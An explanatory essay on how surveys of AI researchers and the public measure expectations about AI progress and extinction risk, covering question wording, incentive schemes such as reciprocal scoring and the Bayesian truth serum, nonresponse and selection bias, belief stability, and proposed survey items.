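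Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't show whether its wording affected the answers. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. But Bouchard's own forecast has not done well. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. AI appears to have already passed the eight-hour software standard, since METR's figure for November 2026 is a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. That figure doesn't measure progress on the scenario's robots. Even if the scenario comes true, it may still have anchored people's answers.

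### How the institute defended the question

The institute's main argument was that a question about votes can be scored. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes, so the organisers can find out who forecasts well. This is a good reason to include such a question, as titotal accepts, but it does not justify leaving out a direct question about what the experts believe.

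Ezra Karger also argued that the panel deserves more trust than any one member. If a stubborn panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to make him predict what his colleagues will say. But a single number can't separate his view of AI from his view of his colleagues. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the members will vote at random.

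Finally, Karger said the mistake has little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. This is fair, since the finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do also rests on the experts' forecasts about white-collar jobs and mathematics. But only a handful of the 18 questions covered AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote the 23%.

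For LEAP's AGI question in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer format that asked for the chance of a majority verdict, so nobody can mistake a share of members for a probability. The answers still depend on respondents' beliefs about both machines and the panel.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. The organisers can pay them as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about 2100.

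John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936, a newspaper contest that readers win by choosing the faces most other readers will choose. A crowd playing such a game can settle on any answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if their answers match. Each could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three write 0, they all win, and none would gain by changing only their own answer.

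Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the work. Writing 0 can no longer win, so they have to do the work too. This holds only if they believe that serious work will lead everyone to the same number, which is doubtful for human extinction. Given the XPT's medians for extinction caused by AI, two teams of experts could win full prizes by writing 3%, and two teams of superforecasters by writing 0.38%.

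The mathematical model behind the method assumes this problem away. In the model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about the prize, with weight *π*. If *t* is her best estimate of the truth and *m* is what she expects the others to say on average, her best forecast is

> *f* = (*αt* + *πm*) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

Suppose Ruth believes the risk is 3% but expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is (3% + 3 × 1%) ÷ 4, or 1.5%, which is neither her belief nor her guess about the others. In the model, a forecaster's belief (*t*) and her guess about the others (*m*) are always equal, because all forecasters have the same kind of evidence and no reason to think the others are biased. But anyone who has read the XPT's results has a reason to think the others are biased.

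The same gap appears if Ruth has read something the other team hasn't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, but if each has a 1% chance, it is about 60%. Whoever finds the article also has to persuade enough team-mates to move the median. The organisers can discourage friends on opposite teams from cheating by keeping membership anonymous or using more than two teams.

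In the main test, in June 2021, 1,284 people (after exclusions), recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group knew that its five most accurate members would each win $100. A second group could win the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the organisers drew the winners at random. The table shows each group's median error in standard units, with lower numbers being more accurate.

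| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked as well as paying for accuracy. Across all five quantiles, it produced only about two-thirds as much improvement, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that people can predict others' central forecasts more easily than the width of their ranges.

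These results may not carry over to questions about 2100. Someone who looked up the latest Covid figures would have come close to both the truth and the superforecasters' forecasts, but no similar figures exist for human extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams' forecasts converged, but the method rewards agreement, so this is weak evidence that they were right.

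### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published a way to reward people for honest opinions when nobody can check them, which he called the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of people will choose each option. They earn more if their own answer is more common than people predicted, and if their predictions are accurate.

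The method relies on what psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked American students to walk around campus wearing a large sign. Those who agreed guessed that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused guessed about 33%. These guesses are partly reasonable, because your own choice is some evidence of what people like you will choose. People therefore usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others think it is, and so expect to earn the most by stating it.

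Suppose 100 researchers answer the question "Is there more than a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction?" Forty, including Karim, say yes, and predict that 50% of the group will say so. The other 60, including Ruth, say no, and predict that 20% will say yes. The score has two parts:

> Information score = ln(share who gave your answer ÷ average prediction for that answer)
>
> Prediction score = Σ actual share × ln(your prediction ÷ actual share)

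The average is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over both answers.

| | Karim (yes) | Ruth (no) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Average prediction for it | 29% | 66% |
| Information score | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.31 | −0.20 |

If Karim had said no to avoid looking alarmist, his total would have been −0.12. Ruth lost points, but honesty was still her best choice given what she expected. She thought 80% would say no and the average prediction for "no" would be about 73%, because people who say yes would predict a lower share. On those figures, "no" would have an information score of +0.09 and "yes" would have −0.18.

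Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if others are honest too, but only for large groups whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in their own opinions. Suppose instead that Karim thinks newspapers have led everyone to overestimate how many researchers are worried. He then expects "yes" to be less common than people predict, so he would do better by saying no, even if his honest answer is yes.

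In the best-known test, published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about research misconduct. They told some participants that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by this method. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. *Choice-matching*, a related method, scores people partly on the predictions of others who picked the same answer.

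These methods reward people for answering sincerely, whether or not they are right. If 100 researchers sincerely hold the same mistaken view, the truth serum gives none of them a reason to reconsider. Psychologists have an obvious motive to hide misconduct, but a researcher answering an anonymous question about 2100 has much less to hide. Carelessness is probably the bigger problem in AI surveys. Reciprocal scoring is better suited to that problem because it rewards effort, at least when the other forecasters are known to be trying.

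### What people think their colleagues believe

A survey can ask people to predict others' opinions without paying them. For the 2022 *NLP Community Metasurvey*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, whether they agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents predicted on average that 47% would. They underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the field needs ideas from linguistics.

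A gap like this shows that researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field. Supporters of scaling may have been disproportionately visible because their results attracted attention. A researcher who doubted that scaling was enough would have thought the field was evenly split, when five in six shared that doubt or had no opinion. Publishing both the predicted and actual figures corrects this impression, whereas a survey that only asked people to describe opinion in their field would have repeated it.

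*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a similar exercise from May 2024, in which 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults predicted when AI systems would be able to perceive or feel, then guessed the median forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities form, both groups gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance. Their guesses about the medians tended to be too early, although in that form each group guessed its own median dates accurately. Claims that AI is already conscious may be one cause of the early guesses, since they get more press coverage than predictions of a long wait.

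Such errors also matter for questions settled by a panel's vote. If researchers can misjudge their colleagues' current opinions by 30 percentage points, they may be at least as far off when they forecast how a panel will vote in 2030, even if they are right about AI.

### A model pair of items

The following items are for a 2027 survey of AI researchers. Respondents first see the definition of automatable remote work from the model question about dates. The items separate what people believe about AI from what they expect a panel to say, as titotal recommends.

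> What do you think is the chance that remote work will be automatable by the end of 2032? In January 2033 we will give the same definition to 300 researchers, chosen at random from the authors at six leading AI conferences that year, and ask them whether remote work was automatable by the end of 2032. What do you think is the chance that more than half of those who reply will say yes? Your two answers can differ if you think the panel might be wrong.

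The belief question comes first and carries no prize, so nobody has a reason to adjust their answer to match what others will say. The panel question has a yes-or-no result, so the organisers can score the answers in 2033 with the Brier score. They should pay everyone in proportion to their accuracy instead of giving a large prize to the best few, because research cited in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* shows that such prizes can encourage extreme forecasts.

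A random half of respondents should also give the chance of a "yes" majority if remote work is automatable by then, and the chance if it isn't. Suppose Ruth gives a 30% chance that it will be automatable, and a 90% chance of a "yes" majority if it is and 15% if it isn't. Her answer to the panel question should then be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 15%, or 37.5%. If she answered 30%, the software can show her the calculation and let her change any of her answers.

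To reward people in 2027, the organisers can also ask them to guess the median answer to the belief question among everyone taking the survey, and pay for accurate guesses as soon as the survey closes. If the median guess is 50% and the median belief is 30%, the organisers should publish both figures. Researchers whose own belief was 30% would then learn that their view was typical, though most of their colleagues had expected a higher median.

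## Who answers, and whether the answers express beliefs

A median describes only the people who answered, and they may differ from the people the organisers wanted to study. It describes their beliefs only if they had beliefs before they were asked and reported them honestly. AI surveys have trouble with both representativeness and belief. In 2023, 85% of the researchers ESPAI reached didn't take part. When AI Impacts showed members of the public an argument that AI might help make music, it affected their estimates of the risk to humanity much as arguments about danger did.

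### The researchers who didn't reply

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 authors' names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, 18,459 of which worked. They received 2,778 responses (15%), which is normal for such a long list. Of the respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share among all the researchers with working addresses could be anywhere from 9% (15% × 58%), if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, to 94%, if all of them would have.

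The truth is unlikely to be near either limit, and the organisers tried to keep the respondents typical. They kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open the survey. They also offered $50, after a pilot in which far more people replied when offered the money. Payment attracts people who don't care about the subject, whom surveys usually miss. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates.

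Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. Even if such people were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, this would have little effect on the average answer. Suppose they put the risk of extinction at 30% on average and everyone else put it at 14.5%. The overall mean would be about 16%, and correcting for their higher response rate would lower it to about 15%.

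Comparing response rates can show whether too few professors replied, but it can't show whether too few sceptics did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them are written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some, for example, require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions.

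ESPAI's other questions provide a partial check on this. Respondents don't have to assume that the machines will exist when they answer the three direct questions about extinction, yet the mean answers to these were higher than for the question that includes that assumption. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to explain why researchers look worried. But all four questions mention extinction, so even someone who would never have raised the subject has to put a number on it. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and points out that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Katja Grace replies that researchers should be asked in at least one survey whether they consider the danger real, which is a good reason to include the question but doesn't make the answers more careful.

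People who leave after reading the questions are a particular concern, because their opinions may be the reason they left. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Many were probably busy, but suppose they all agreed with Dietterich and would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. Adding them to the 2,704 people who answered that question would lower the share who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, so the median would fall below 5%. A vague invitation can't prevent people from leaving because of their opinions, since they find out what the survey is about when they open it.

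Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. If they are, this should have little effect on the extinction figures, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority hardly affected them. Mitchell also objects that the organisers left out AI ethics conferences. The response rate doesn't reflect this omission, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

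Organisers could learn more by following up with a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose they offer 300 of them $200 each to answer one question, nearly all accept, and 40% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Combining this with the 58% among the 15% who replied gives an estimate of 43% for the whole list (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 40%). The follow-up would cost about $60,000, less than half the cost of paying each of the 2,778 respondents $50.

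### Surveying people who chose the subject

The February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders drew its respondents from people its organisers had invited to a meeting on existential risk. The organisers published the answers of those who agreed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times ESPAI's median for the same kind of disaster from AI within 100 years. The organisers acknowledge that most people who work on these risks have already decided that the risks deserve attention.

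This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 computer scientists, 1,000 put the risk at 25% or more. If 5% of those 1,000 go to work on AI safety, and only 0.1% of the other 9,000 do, the field will have 50 worried members and 9 others. A survey of the field would find that 85% put the risk at 25% or more, compared with 10% of the whole group, even though nobody had learned anything by working in the field.

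Selection probably lowers ESPAI's figures too, because somebody who thinks AI research may kill everyone has a reason to leave the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions such career choices as a possible source of bias in the researchers' answers. The leaders have also spent more time on the question, so their higher estimates may partly reflect knowledge. To separate the effects of selection and knowledge, organisers would need to survey people before they choose a career and again some years later.

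### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The same difficulty arises with people who work at AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

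*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August 2026. They came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff that month. Both groups judged when AI could match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from everyday e-mails to a Nobel-level discovery.

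The public could answer "don't know" and the staff couldn't, although they could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" on each question, and the analysts excluded them from the results. If the share was in that range for the Nobel question, 31% to 34% of all the adults said they expected such a discovery, rather than 39%. The gap between the public and the staff is so wide that this hardly matters, but it would matter if the figures being compared were 39% and 45%.

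The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, so ignorance of that doesn't explain the gap. Experience may explain part of it, since 59% of staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. The staff may also know about unreleased models.

Self-selection must contribute as well, because people who expect little from AI rarely apply to build it. Anthropic could estimate its effect by surveying new employees in their first week. Their answers should already resemble those of long-serving colleagues if self-selection causes the gap, but be closer to the public's if inside knowledge causes it.

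The staff also have a financial interest in AI's success, and their employer asked the questions, so they may have answered to make the company look good. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This is some evidence against deliberate flattery, because employees who wanted to flatter the company would have had a reason to deny that link. The survey can't rule out that their financial interest could also have influenced what they sincerely believe.

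Even if the staff's forecast comes true, we still won't know which explanation is correct, because people who join an AI company out of enthusiasm will be right whenever progress is fast.

### The same question nine months later

People with settled beliefs should give similar answers when asked again, unless they have learned something in between. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with a second sample of 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%. Similar totals show only that the population's answers are stable, because if 40% say yes each time, they could be different people.

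LEAP's organisers can track individual panellists' answers over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they asked panellists how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by no more than one level, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

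In 2026, 74% of panellists gave an answer within one level of their first, but this could happen by chance. One level is a large difference on this scale, as large as the one between credit cards and electricity, and most people's expected levels probably lie close together. If those levels were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, and every panellist drew a new answer at random from that distribution in 2026, 74% would still have landed within one level of their first answer. If the standard deviation were 1.2 levels, only 44% would have, and the observed 74% would be good evidence of stability.

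The correlation between people's first and second answers would settle whether the answers express beliefs. A high correlation would mean that the panellists who expected the most in 2025 still did in 2026, even though the average answer rose by 0.2 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Those averages greatly understate how much individuals changed their answers, because about 69 of the 264 people moved by more than a level and most of their moves cancelled out.

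### After one argument

Changes in people's answers within a few minutes are harder to attribute to news. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes four casual polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

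In the largest poll, 20% raised their answer, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people, because if people had changed their answers at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 people to 75 would occur about 7% of the time.

The eleventh argument was a control. Grace and her co-author Nathan Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from the top for how compelling people found it. Some respondents must have been rating something other than the argument's content, perhaps how confident it sounded.

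Respondents were also sensitive to presentation. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. These were separate polls, not random halves of one, so something else may have changed too. People who answered by moving a slider changed their estimates most often, perhaps only because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice.

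The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, and a reader's comment suggests why. The argument described experts as giving extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but the respondents' own median estimate was 11% and their mean 24%. Someone who had said 20% would have good reason to lower their estimate after reading that experts say 5%.

### After one evening

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard University event on a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, covers the 89 people whose surveys from before and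 after the event they could match.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the change, because respondents could choose only among seven wide ranges. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended strongly on how much people said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change (points) |
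|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' fall comes from two people, so it means little. The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.

No comparison audience heard a talk on another subject and answered the same questions twice, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers anyway. If random changes go up as often as down, subtracting the people who went down from those who went up roughly corrects for chance. In the AI Impacts poll, 20% went up and 15% went down, which leaves 5% whom the arguments persuaded. At Harvard, 29 people went up and 6 went down, which leaves 23, or 26% of the sample. The evening therefore probably persuaded some people, although the correction fails if some of those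 who went down also changed their minds for good reasons.

Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk annoyed them. Kestin and Soares concede that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after hearing a speaker argue for it, even though the poll was anonymous. They asked about familiarity only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known. They also didn't repeat the poll a month later, so we don't know whether the change in risk estimates lasted.

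### Learning or improvising

Newcomers can have beliefs and still change them easily, because someone who has heard little about a subject should move further after an hour of arguments than someone who has heard them all before. The results in the table could come from people who had beliefs and learned something, or from people who made up both numbers on the spot.

The music argument is better evidence of improvisation, because it contained no relevant information. People also improvise answers on other subjects. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had invented.

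The political scientist Philip Converse found a way to distinguish real changes of opinion from improvised answers. In the 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. If people's opinions gradually change, their answers should match less well after four years than after two. On an obscure question about the government's role in housing and electric power, the answers matched about equally well over both intervals. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm views and that the rest answered more or less at random each time.

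LEAP's organisers could use the same method by asking panellists about AI's impact a third time, in 2027. If the 2025 answers predict the 2027 answers as well as they predict the 2026 ones, most of the individual changes between 2025 and 2026 were probably noise. If they predict the 2027 answers less well, that would suggest panellists had really changed their minds.

### Answers that take a side

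Some people use a question about AI to show whose side they are on. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. Democrats may sincerely expect more harm, perhaps because they follow different news. But people can also answer "very serious" to complain about technology companies or a government friendly to them.

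Paying for correct answers to factual questions helps separate what people believe from what they say to support their party. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about matters such as unemployment by more than half. Much of the gap therefore came from people who gave the answer that suited their party even though they knew or suspected it was wrong. Survey organisers can't pay for correct answers about 2100, but they could pay a random half of respondents for correct answers about AI's present abilities. If payment narrows the gap between parties on those questions, some respondents are probably also answering questions about the future to support their party.

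People may also find it easier to voice concern when it doesn't oblige them to do anything. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, as Pew did. A designer who says she is worried about losing her own job will look foolish if she does nothing about it, such as retraining, but nobody expects her to act on a worry about society.

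Answers about jobs seem to reflect people's circumstances. In a study by Anthropic, people in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their work three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. A general attitude to technology alone would not obviously explain this difference.

### Whether people act on their expectations

A commenter on the AI Impacts polls doubts that respondents meant what they said, because the world would look very different if the typical person really expected a 1 in 9 chance of extinction. The strength of this objection depends largely on what such a person could do about the risk. Suppose Karim is saving for retirement in 35 years and thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money. That lowers the value of his savings about as much as earning one percentage point less interest each year, since 1.01 to the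 power 35 is about 1.42 and 1 ÷ 1.42 is about 0.7. Few people would rearrange their lives over one percentage point of interest. A 1 in 9 chance of extinction is equivalent to losing only about a third of a point.

Expectations about AI can also raise or lower saving. A translator who fears for her job should save more, while an investor who expects AI to make everyone rich can afford to save less. If a survey found no connection between AI expectations and saving, the two effects might have cancelled out.

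Economists have studied the link between expectations and behaviour for longer, and usually find that it is real but modest. In *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (2015), Olivier Armantier and colleagues asked Americans what inflation they expected, then let them choose between investments whose payoffs depended on inflation. Most people's choices fitted their stated expectations. Those whose choices didn't fit tended to have less education and to be less comfortable with numbers.

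The link between stated beliefs and behavior is weaker outside the laboratory. For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and colleagues matched investors' survey answers to their accounts at the investment company Vanguard. People who expected stock returns to be one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their money in stocks. A standard formula sets the ideal percentage in stocks at their expected return above a safe investment, divided by risk aversion times the variance of returns. With a risk aversion of 4 and a standard deviation of 20%, an extra point of expected return should add 0.01 ÷ (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points, roughly nine times the observed difference. The link was stronger among investors who were confident in their beliefs or paid more attention to their accounts.

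In economics, the nearest parallel to a survival question is one about a person's own death. Michael Hurd, James Smith and Julie Zissimopoulos found in 2004 that Americans who gave themselves a very low chance of reaching old age retired and claimed their pensions earlier than others, but not by much. If people respond only a little to the prospect of their own early death, a weak response to AI risk wouldn't show that they don't believe the risk they state.

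Evidence about AI itself mostly concerns whether people use it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults agreed in May 2026 that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Since these shares add up to 129%, at least 29% of adults must have both agreed with the statement and used a model. Their use doesn't contradict their answer, because one person who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool without benefiting society.

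Career choices are a better test of belief, since people give up a great deal to change careers. The 59 safety leaders had built their working lives around the risk they described, which is good evidence that they believe in it, though it isn't evidence that they are right. Support for a policy is a much weaker test. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but agreeing didn't require them to give up anything, including any other priority.

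### Four checks to add

The following items are for a 2027 survey of researchers or the public. Everyone answers the first question twice, two weeks apart.

> What is the chance that, by the end of 2100, humanity has become extinct but would have survived without AI? If you think nobody can sensibly put a number on this, tick the box instead. What is your main reason for not giving a much lower answer? What is your main reason for not giving a much higher one? In the past 12 months, have your expectations about AI led you to change how much you save, what you invest in, your job or your training? If so, what did you change, and what did you expect to happen?

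Two weeks is long enough for most people to forget their exact answer and short enough that AI risk should change little. The organisers should calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers after sorting them into ranges such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, so that a few answers of 90% don't dominate. If the correlation is 0.6 and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, about 60% of the variation between people is lasting and the other 40% is temporary. This temporary variation also weakens the measured correlation between beliefs and behaviour. A true correlation of 0.3 between belief and saving would appear as 0.3 × √0.6, or 0.23, even if people reported their saving perfectly.

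Splitting respondents at random can test Dietterich's objection. Half would answer questions about AI's benefits and present harms first and the questions about extinction last, and the other half would answer the extinction questions first. The organisers should compare the answers, how many people tick the box and how many leave. If 5% leave one version and 15% leave the other, the subject is driving people away, and the organisers should contact some of those who left.

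The question about behaviour covers the past year because saying you would change jobs is easier than changing them. Respondents also report what they expected, so that an analyst can distinguish a translator who saves more from an investor who saves less. Most people will have changed nothing, which isn't evidence of insincerity, especially if they gave a small risk. Comparing how much people with large and small estimates changed their behaviour is more useful.

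The two questions about reasons help to catch misunderstandings. Someone who answers 15% and explains that extinction is almost impossible has probably used the number to mean "low". But asking for reasons can change an answer. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who were first asked to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam. The organisers should therefore ask for reasons after people have given their number, and ask only a random half of them. They can then compare that half's answers two weeks later with everyone else's.
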